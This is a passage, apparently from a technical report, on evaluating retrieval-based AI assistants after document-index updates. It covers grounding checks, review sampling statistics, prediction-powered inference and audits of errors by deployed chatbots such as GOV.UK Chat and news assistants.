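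Considering two of the questions together can help locate a fault. If the search returned the right passages but they don't support the model's answer, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. If the retrieved passages fully support an answer that is still wrong, the fault is more likely to be in the documents or the search.

### When the document is wrong

The main objection to grounding checks is that they can pass an answer that accurately repeats a wrong document. In Korn's experiment, one false passage led a plain retrieval system to give the false answer to about a third of all the questions. A grounding check would presumably have passed most of those answers, because a retrieved passage supported them.

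Some direct evidence also suggests that an answer's support in the documents is distinct from its quality. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of whether 96 answers about a telecommunications business were factual and relevant. Four measures of faithfulness or hallucination correlated only weakly with the ratings. Brabant expected this, because those measures are calculated without a correct answer for comparison. The test covered only one system, which used GPT-3.5, so the correlations may differ for newer models.

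Adding more grounding checks won't solve the problem, because a language-model judge, a number matcher and a citation check would all compare the answer with the same wrong passage and tend to pass it. Răduță and colleagues argue that several layers let through fewer errors when the layers are independent, because an error has to get past all of them. For example, if two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. Catching an error that comes from the passage requires a source outside the prompt, such as a register of current documents or a pharmacist who knows the drug.

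Defenders of grounding checks can reply that the checks narrow the search for the error. True passages can't entail a false answer, so if a false answer follows from its passages, at least one of them must be false. A reviewer at the hospital would have three short passages to read, and correcting the false one would also correct other answers that depend on it. If an answer is unsupported, there may be no document to correct.

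This is a good argument, and probably the best reason to run these checks after an update. But it holds only if the answer follows strictly from the passages, and a check can pass an answer that doesn't.

The argument is weaker when passages conflict. Suppose the search returns two versions of a shop's returns policy, one allowing 30 days and the other 60. Whichever number the model gives, one version supports it and the other contradicts it. A check that looks for support in any passage will pass both answers, and one that looks for contradictions will flag both. Someone looking for the error has only two passages to compare, but still needs a date or a version label to choose between them.

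Grounding checks are weakest when the search misses a relevant passage. Suppose the new guideline had said that the *usual* adult dose of tarvexin is 500 mg twice daily. All three passages in the prompt would then be true, and the assistant could repeat them accurately to a doctor whose patient has severe kidney disease. A reviewer who read only those passages would find nothing to correct, because the warning is on the kidney page, which the search left out. A grounding check can flag anything the model adds from memory to fill the gap, since no passage supports it, but it can't flag a missing warning because it only checks claims the answer makes.

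## What reviewing a sample can and cannot detect

A pharmacist who reads the hospital assistant's answer about tarvexin may notice that the kidney warning is missing, an omission a grounding check can't detect. But people have time to read only a small part of what an assistant writes. After an update, a team might read 200 or 300 answers and release the new index if they find no errors. Finding none can mean a lot or almost nothing, depending mainly on how rare the errors are and how the team chose the answers.

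### The chance of seeing a bad answer

Suppose a share p of all answers are bad, and a reviewer reads a random n of them. Each answer is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of answers that are bad | Chance that 200 answers include one | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
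|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | about 300,000 |

The last row could describe a wrong number on a page that few people ask about. An assistant that answers a million questions a year would repeat that number about ten times. A team that read 200 of the answers would have a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it.

The formula also works backwards. If a reviewer finds no errors in n answers, the usual approach is to rule out any error rate that would have put at least one bad answer in the sample more than 95% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

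p ≈ 3/n.

When a reviewed sample contains no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. If reviewers check 300 answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a month could be giving up to 500 bad answers a month.

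*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. At n = 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more general formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, so if reviewers find no errors in 300 answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.5%.

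The true rate may be far lower than the upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups, but their limits are higher because they contain fewer answers. If only 12 of the 300 answers were about tarvexin, the exact limit for tarvexin answers is 22%.

All of this assumes a random sample of the questions people really ask. If the developers wrote the questions themselves, a clean result supports a conclusion only about those questions. Near-duplicate questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since the answers to thirty versions of one question will probably all be right or all be wrong.

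### How many errors reviewers catch

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a sample of answers. If a reviewer notices a share s of the bad answers (the reviewer's sensitivity), the chance that an answer is bad and the reviewer flags it is ps. The chance of catching at least one is

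1 − (1 − ps)^n,

and the rule of three becomes 3/(ns). With p at 1% and a sensitivity of 70%, a 95% chance of catching an error takes 427 answers in place of 300.

Real reviewers may do much worse than 70%. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked errors in each section of the answers, and GPT-5 separately did the same. Medical experts and professional fact checkers then judged 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

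Individual first reviewers caught about 20% of the errors that the experts or fact checkers confirmed, and GPT-5 caught 71% to 80%. Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said the section contained a major error. The same team also used GPT-5 and medical experts to check another medical dataset, and the experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 reported in sections the original annotators had passed.

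The 20% may understate how well the first reviewers did. The experts saw GPT-5's comments before their final ruling, and they counted some faults, such as missing information, that the first reviewers' instructions did not cover. But an error that everybody missed was unlikely to reach the experts, which makes both the human reviewers and GPT-5 look better than they were. Judging medical truth is probably harder than comparing an answer with the passages behind it.

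Reviewers did somewhat better in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), where physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as false statements. The automated judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* were much weaker on omissions in clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to make them usable. A human reviewer could therefore be one of the better defences against the hospital's missing kidney warning, even with a modest chance of noticing it.

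If reviewers notice 20% of the errors they read, a team needs to read about 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of answers. If the team reads 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 5%.

#### Answers with sources

The evidence closest to a document assistant comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had trained assessors compare sentences from 45 sets of system answers with the first passage each sentence cited, and label the support as full, partial or none. Assessors who hadn't seen GPT-4o's label gave the same one for 56% of 6,742 pairs. On other topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label first and agreed with it for 72% of pairs.

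A new reviewer judged 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed. The reviewer sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. In other cases they approved a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already believed it.

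Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models could replace human assessors for this task. That seems a little strong, because the evidence comes from one additional reviewer and only from disputed pairs. The study also doesn't report the assessors' sensitivity. But it does show that a reviewer can have the source at hand and still not compare it carefully. The rise to 72% may be partly because the assessors deferred to GPT-4o, so a team that wants an independent human verdict should hide the automated one until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

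#### Agreement is a poor guide

Teams often report how often reviewers agree, but agreement is a weak indication of how many errors they catch. Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers gave matching labels in 85% of comparisons, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. As with automated checks, high agreement is easy to reach when most of the text is fine.

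A low alpha can also be misleading, because it can occur even when raters mostly agree. The three people who rated answers for *The Coverage Illusion* had an alpha of 0.01 because their ratings were nearly all high and so varied very little.

Reviewers also seem to approve a text that is mostly good despite one bad sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four public datasets in which people had given each summary a single label for faithfulness. Depending on the dataset, five language models all flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had approved. An annotator checked 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

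Zhang and colleagues think the original annotators judged each summary by its average quality. Inattention could produce a similar pattern, but in either case the sensible remedy is to ask annotators for a verdict on every claim. Cecil and Freedman's results support this, since most of their longer answers with the highest possible overall rating had an error in at least one section.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive. Labellers missed fewer positives when the cases used for feedback had a more balanced mix of positives and negatives. Bad answers may be far rarer than 20% after an update, so a reviewer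 who has just approved 200 answers in a row may well be reading less carefully than at the start.

A team can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by mixing known bad answers into the review queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their sensitivity is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 82%. The added answers also make errors more common in the queue, which might help keep reviewers alert. Real failures from earlier updates work better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot.

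Two reviewers are slightly more likely to find a problem if they read different answers than if they read the same ones. If 1% of answers are bad and each reviewer catches 20% of the bad answers they read, two people who independently read the same 300 answers have a 66% chance of catching at least one error, compared with 70% if each reads a different 300. Having both read the same answers makes more sense when they have different expertise, or when the team wants to know the error rate and not just whether errors exist.

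### Choosing answers that the update touched

Most updates affect only some questions, so much of a random sample consists of answers the update didn't affect. Suppose an update changes the passages the model receives for 2% of questions and spoils 5% of those answers. It then spoils 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of all answers. A random sample of 300 answers has only a 26% chance of including a spoiled one. If the sample is drawn only from questions whose passages changed, 300 answers will almost certainly include a spoiled one, and 59 are enough for a 95% chance.

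Targeting helps even more when reviewers miss most errors. If they recognized 20% of the errors they saw, they would catch at least one in the random sample 6% of the time and in the targeted sample 95% of the time.

Software can find the touched questions by running saved questions through the search on both snapshots and comparing the passages. This takes little computation because the language model doesn't have to write anything. At the hospital, the comparison would pick out the tarvexin question because the kidney page had dropped out of its results. For an untouched question, the model receives the same prompt as before, so the update can't have made the answer worse, although it may have been bad already.

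For that reason, a team can't estimate the overall error rate directly from a targeted sample. A team that wants both figures can also review some untouched questions and weight each group's error rate by its share of real use. In the example, the overall rate is 0.02 times the rate among touched questions plus 0.98 times the rate among untouched ones.

The gain from this filter depends on how few questions the update touches. If it touches 2% of them, reviewing one targeted answer is as useful as reviewing fifty random ones. By the rough baseline from the index experiments, routine growth of 2% in the documents could change the top ten passages for about one question in five, which would reduce the gain to a factor of five. After a large expansion, the gain disappears. When Ning and Li enlarged their index sevenfold, no question kept the same eight documents, so a sample of touched questions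 would have been an ordinary random sample.

Reviewers can next try selecting the cases where the answer itself changed. Ning and Li recommend reading the stable flips, where one consistent answer replaced another, and having people review any high-impact changes. Their 40 stable flips accounted for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess answer churn, so reading 40 pairs of answers would have covered nearly all of the measured effect.

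That greatly reduces the amount of reading, but it relies on an automated judge to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The judge might treat "500 mg twice daily" as the same answer with or without the kidney exception, because the dose is the same. Its instructions should therefore include checking for missing conditions and warnings. The filter also skips answers that should have changed but didn't, such as an old dose that the model still gives after the hospital has deleted the page.

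### Reading answers or reading documents

A team can also review the documents that changed. Suppose an update adds 40 documents, and one contains a false dose that affects the answer to one question in 100,000. A reviewer who notices 70% of the errors they read has a 70% chance of catching it by reading all 40 documents. To have the same chance by reading random answers, that reviewer would need to read about 172,000.

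The chance of catching an error by reviewing documents doesn't depend on how often anyone asks about it, so document review is the better method for rare but serious mistakes of fact. It loses much of this advantage if the team reads only a sample. If one of 4,000 new documents is false, a random sample of 200 has only a 5% chance of including it, and a reviewer who reads it may still miss the error.

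Document review can't find errors that come from how documents interact, such as the displacement of the kidney page. The model can also combine true statements into a false answer. It might take the 500 mg dose from a page about adults and the number of days from a page about children, and tell a parent to give a child the adult dose, although both pages are correct.

Some updates, such as replacing the embedding model or the ranking method, don't change any documents. Reviewers can detect problems with these updates only by checking the search results and answers.

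An intermediate option is to review displaced passages. The search comparison that finds touched questions can also list each old passage that fell out of the results and the new passage that replaced it. A pharmacist who saw "Severe kidney disease: halve each dose of tarvexin" on that list would recognise the problem within seconds. The list could become very long after a large expansion, so a team might limit it to passages containing words such as "except", "unless" or "severe", although this would miss exceptions worded differently.

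### Combining automated verdicts with human ones

An automated check can cover every answer, while people can review only a few hundred. But when bad answers are rare, counting the check's flags gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, and the check flags 80% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). It would flag about 575 answers, of which 495 would be good.

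| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The check flags 5.75% of the answers, nearly six times the true rate, and only 14% of the flagged answers are bad.

#### Correcting for the check's mistakes

If the team knows the check's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. The flagged share is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) times the share of good answers. Solving for the true rate gives

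(flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75, or 1%. It comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Correcting the measured error rate for the check's own mistakes works only if the check's specificity is known very precisely. Assuming a specificity of 96%, the same data give an estimated true error rate of 2.3%. Assuming 94%, they give a negative rate, which is impossible. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 good answers labelled by people. With that much labelling, the team could have estimated the error rate from the human labels alone.

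The measured specificity of a check also depends on how a bad answer is defined. In the planted-error test by Selvam and Ghosh, the labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted error. Under these labels, 209 of the judges' flags counted as false alarms, 176 of them on answers that declined or reported conflicting evidence. The human review confirmed none of those it checked as a false alarm. A team that used such labels would therefore underestimate the check's specificity. An update that leads to more abstentions could also change the true specificity, so figures from the old snapshot may not hold for the new one.

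#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate without separate measurements of the check's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of answers that the check has also judged. The team calculates how much the check overstates the error rate in that sample, then subtracts that amount from the share of the other answers that the check flagged.

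Suppose people label 400 answers and find 4 bad ones (1%), while the grounding check flags 24 of the same 400 (6%). The check overstates the rate by 5 percentage points. If it flags 5.75% of the other 9,600 answers, the estimated rate of bad answers is 5.75 − 5, or 0.75%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the automated verdicts a weight λ:

human rate + λ × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in the human sample).

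Setting λ = 1 gives the same calculation as before, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the check. The best value of λ depends on how closely the check's verdicts follow the human ones. In this example it is about 0.13, which gives an estimate of 0.97%.

The next table shows how precise each method would be, using the variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues. It assumes 400 human labels, 9,600 other answers that only the check has judged, and the same sensitivity and specificity as above.

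| Method | Margin of error if 1% of answers are bad | Margin of error if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.0 points | ±3.9 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±2.9 points | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.9 points | ±2.7 points |

When a fifth of answers are bad, PPI++ cuts the margin of error by about a third. Achieving the same cut with human labels alone would take more than twice as many. If only 1% are bad, most flags are false alarms, so the flagged share mainly reflects the check's mistakes. PPI++ then hardly helps, and the simpler version more than doubles the margin. The human sample has only about four bad answers, so all the margins in the middle column are rough.

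Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated error rates of 10% and above, so they did not test the 1% case. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data. Some of the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were roughly a third as wide as those from the sensitivity and specificity correction.

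These methods treat human labels as the truth. If 1% of answers are bad and people notice only 20% of those, the estimate will settle near 0.2%, however many automated verdicts the team adds. Poor labels can also make a good check look bad. When Cecil and Freedman compared GPT-5's flags with the first reviewers' unanimous labels, only 2% of the flags looked right, but 90% did after experts and fact checkers had ruled.

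The human sample also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though some newer methods let earlier results influence which items are chosen. If people labeled only flagged answers in the example, the check would seem to overstate the error rate by 86 points, and subtracting that from 5.75% would give a negative error rate.

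Reading flagged answers is a good way to find errors. Since 14% of flagged answers are bad, a careful reviewer needs to read only 20 to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one, compared with about 300 random answers. But the reviewer would miss the 20 bad answers that the check passed, along with any answer that faithfully repeats a wrong document. A reasonable plan is to use the flags to find errors and a separate random sample to estimate how common they are.

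### Comparing the same questions before and after

To find out whether an update made answers worse, a team should ask both snapshots the same questions. Suppose 10% of answers to 400 questions were bad before an update. Afterwards, 16 good answers have become bad and 4 bad ones have become good, so 13% are bad. The increase is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the team had asked each snapshot a different set of 400 questions, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the team could not rule out chance as the cause of the increase.

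Pairing helps because questions whose answers stayed good or stayed bad drop out of the comparison. If the update made no difference overall, the 20 changes should split about evenly between better and worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 about once in 85 tries. The direction of the changes matters more here than their number. Ning and Li found 46 lost matches against 34 gained, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, even if all the comparisons were independent. Their small fall in accuracy could easily have been luck.

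Ordinary variation between runs shifts answers in both directions, so it shouldn't create a net change by itself. But it makes the result noisier, which is another reason to collect two answers per question from each snapshot, as Ning and Li did.

Comparing answers from before and after the update can also save reading, because reviewers can skip pairs that say the same thing. They should see the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which answer is new, since a reviewer who helped write the new guideline might favour answers based on it. Skipping matching pairs is safe for measuring the change, but reviewers will miss any error that appears in both answers of a skipped pair.

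### Testing every week

A hospital that updates its index every week may run the same test 52 times a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%.

The team should expect two or three false alarms. If it holds back a good update each time, people may start to ignore the test, even when an alarm is real.

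One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each raises an alarm only on a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. This makes real problems harder to detect. Alternatively, the team can repeat the test on new questions after an alarm, and act only if the second test fails too. This lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%. However, if a single test detects a fault 80% of the time, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time. For faults that could seriously injure someone, the team may prefer to accept the false alarms.

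Weekly comparisons can also miss a slow decline. If each weekly update spoils another 0.1% of answers, a test of a few hundred questions is unlikely to detect the change in any one week, but after a year the updates will have spoiled more than 5% of answers. Comparing the current snapshot with one from several months ago, as well as with last week's, would make the decline much easier to see.

Clean weekly results can't simply be added together over a year. Asking the same 300 questions every week is not the same as testing 15,600 different questions, and developers who keep seeing those questions may end up fixing the answers to them and little else. Even with new questions each week, earlier results come from versions of the document index that no longer exist.

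### Which reviews catch which errors

Reviewing a much larger sample would still miss some errors. If the reviewer learned the wrong dose from the same source as the document's author, the sensitivity s is zero for that error, so no sample size would catch it. Only a reviewer with an independent source could find it. An error that appears only with unusual wording, such as a nickname for a drug, can go undetected if none of the saved questions used that wording. Testing several phrasings of the riskiest questions would help. If a dose changes a month after the review, answers that were right when the reviewers approved them may now be wrong.

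| Error | Random sample of answers | Answers to touched questions | Every changed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as 1% of answers | Likely to catch it with 300 answers and a careful reviewer | Catches it with fewer answers if the update caused it | Catches it only if a changed document contains the mistake |
| Rare, such as one answer in 100,000 | Almost certain to miss it | Catches it only if the saved questions include an affected one and the filter leaves few others | Good chance for a false statement, none for displacement |
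| Confined to one topic | Likely to miss it, because few answers concern the topic | Good chance if the sample covers each affected topic | Good chance if the mistake is in a changed document |
| Triggered by unusual wording | Likely to miss it, because few users phrase the question that way | Catches it only if the saved questions include that wording | Misses it if the document is correct |
| Shared by source and reviewer | Misses it, because the reviewer believes it too | Misses it for the same reason | Misses it unless the reader consults an independent source |
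| Arising after the review | Misses it, because the answers were right when reviewed | Misses it until a new update triggers another review | Misses it unless someone rechecks documents that have not changed |

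## Evidence from deployed systems

When an assistant in public use gives a wrong answer, outsiders usually see only the answer and perhaps a link. The error could have come from an outdated page, a search that missed the right page, or a model that misread the page or answered from memory. To attribute the error to a document, an investigator has to identify the passage the model received and match it to the error. The evidence is stronger if somebody then corrected the document and the answer changed, but few public cases meet either condition.

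### An old fee, a 2006 vaccine trial and the wrong pope

*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a case at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £13 online or £40 by post. These figures seem to refer to the fee for registering a company, though not every charity has to be one. Since 1 February 2026, that fee has been £100 online or £124 by post. The main government page was up to date, but according to Di Tunno and Starr, the summary drew on an old page that mentioned charities and that nobody maintained or used.

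This is probably a real case of an outdated document causing a wrong answer, and it closely resembles the Wikipedia experiment with old and new versions. But the department made the diagnosis itself, and Di Tunno and Starr do not identify the page, show what Google retrieved, or report whether the summary improved once they had dealt with the problem.

The department then searched for similar guidance and found 150 pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. A reviewer with limited time would start with the most popular pages and might never reach these. The department redirected them, partly because people in its user research had skipped the banners that mark withdrawn pages. Some redirects lead to the National Archives, and one reader asked whether AI systems could still find the old text there, but there is no published answer.

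Di Tunno also compares answers from Microsoft's Copilot before and after the department published a new page on energy ratings for holiday lets. Copilot first answered that owners must have a rating of E or higher, and later that the requirement depends on several factors. The new page may well have caused the improvement, but one comparison can't rule out ordinary variation between answers or a change of model.

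An assistant's own citation can provide better evidence. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected several examples in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably correct when the BBC published it. Of the cases here, this one can most confidently be attributed to an old document.

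In the same study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death and the election of Leo XIV. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle that does not contain the claim. Gemini gave no source. Copilot cited a Wikipedia page about Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT and Gemini may have answered from memory, as some products did in the canary study, while Copilot seems to have retrieved the news of his death but failed to use it. None of the three errors was clearly caused by a document.

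### Fact checks as updates

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran something close to an update experiment on the live web. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards, when the assistants' search tools could in principle find the new article.

In five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors by AI assistants, 33 from before it published the relevant fact check and 6 from after. Several assistants corrected themselves and cited the fact check, which is good evidence that the new document changed their answers. For instance, Grok and one Gemini model stopped describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, though two other Gemini models continued to do so. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly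 attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

The errors that persisted are harder to explain, because an outsider can't tell whether the search missed the article or the model received it but didn't use it.

The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate either, because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked. Some entries cover several models, and the questions were all about claims Full Fact had already chosen to check. Many concerned images or videos. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves, and that testing through a developer interface does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

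Google made a similar objection about the interface and added that the Gemini models were out of date. When it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

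### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) provides much less evidence about retrieval than about liability, though it is often treated as an example of retrieval failure. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

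The decision does not establish that the chatbot "fabricated" the refund policy, although the law firm Manatt says so in *AI Gone Wild*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether it used retrieval, or even a language model. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may have had only prewritten replies. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That would fit an old script, a badly worded one, or several other designs.

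The tribunal did not need to know the technical cause to decide the case. It asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. This is a sensible way to decide whether a customer should get their money back. But because courts can resolve such disputes without finding the technical cause, more judgments would not necessarily provide more evidence about retrieval.

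The case shows that a chatbot's wrong answer can cost a user money even when the right one is on another page of the same website. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and had no reason to check its answer against that page.

### The UK government's evaluation of its own assistant

An operator can inspect parts of its system that outsiders cannot, so its own evaluations should be more informative. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, has published several accounts of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from official guidance. In *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS explains that retrieval was a better choice than training a model further because the website changes frequently. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), software filters the pages before each search to favour authoritative and current ones.

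GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest.

| Pilot | Users | Questions asked | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 |
| App | 641 | 2,670 | 1,338 |

Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, but GDS does not report how many the experts judged. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that experts from the tax authority, HMRC, scored some answers during an earlier trial. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every requirement for published guidance. GDS says inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer can still be dangerous, as the missing kidney warning was in the hospital example.

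The rise to 90% is encouraging, but it reflects many changes. GDS improved the search, the instructions and the handling of unclear questions, and moved to newer models, while departments presumably kept revising their guidance. In these accounts, GDS does not report how many errors followed a content update or say whether it recorded which version of the index produced each answer. It may have such records internally, and other operators may have published their own figures.

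GDS quietly released the assistant to users of its app on 26 March 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch in mid-May, and that performance matched the recent pilot. If the assistant had answered every question and 10% of its answers had fallen short of the standard, there would have been about 1,500 such answers in seven weeks, many of them only incomplete.

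One wrong answer became public at the launch. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked the assistant whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme "does not have an upper income limit". The limit is £100,000 (LBC, *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*).

LBC's report does not show the passages GOV.UK Chat retrieved, so the cause of the error is unknown. The assistant uses only official pages, but the search may have returned a page that described the scheme without mentioning the limit. The search may also have found the limit and the model misread it. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that GDS keeps logs for 12 months. These logs might show the cause if they include the retrieved passages.

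### Audits of news answers

Audits of news assistants use a common design for many questions, so they can measure error rates on those questions, but they are less useful for finding what caused the errors.

In a study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to the same 30 questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave the answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Outdated information was among the most common faults, but the EBU and BBC do not report how often it occurred.

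They do distinguish between old sources and current sources that an assistant misrepresented. The bird flu answer belongs to the first group. ChatGPT made the second kind of error when it answered that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan. The BBC article it cited reported that they had reopened it during his appeal, so replacing the article would not have prevented the error.

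These results may overstate the problem for today's users. The products have changed since, and on the BBC's own questions the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Each question also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which could have led it to an old article from that broadcaster when a newer one existed elsewhere.

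A more recent audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tried to classify the causes. It tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC articles in six languages, mostly published within the previous day. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly overall, and the best scored 95.6%. In a smaller one-day test, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

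Three language models then assigned a cause to each of the 1,497 errors. The table combines three of the smaller categories, which all involve misreading the evidence.

| Assigned cause | Errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The chatbot misread the evidence | 139 | 9.3% |
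| The chatbot's answer was malformed | 137 | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |

The first two rows together account for 71.5% of the errors, or 8.5% of all the answers. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that finding the right source is a bigger problem than understanding it. This seems broadly right, and it fits the experiment on a fictional company's documents.

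The exact shares are less reliable. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, and for 9.4% no two agreed, so a fixed order of priority determined the cause. The judges also had incomplete evidence about what the chatbots had read. Three of the six chatbots gave no link in roughly one answer in seven, and software could not follow the links from the two Gemini models.

A "related source with different details" may still be a good document. A chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The two figures may describe different periods or groups of sailors, so both could be correct. The chatbot was wrong only because the question was about the BBC's figure.

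Stale documents could have caused well over the 1.8% of errors shown in the last row. An old figure could count as a different detail in a related source, and some searches could have found nothing because the index was stale and did not yet include an article from that morning. The audit can't show how much higher the true share is.

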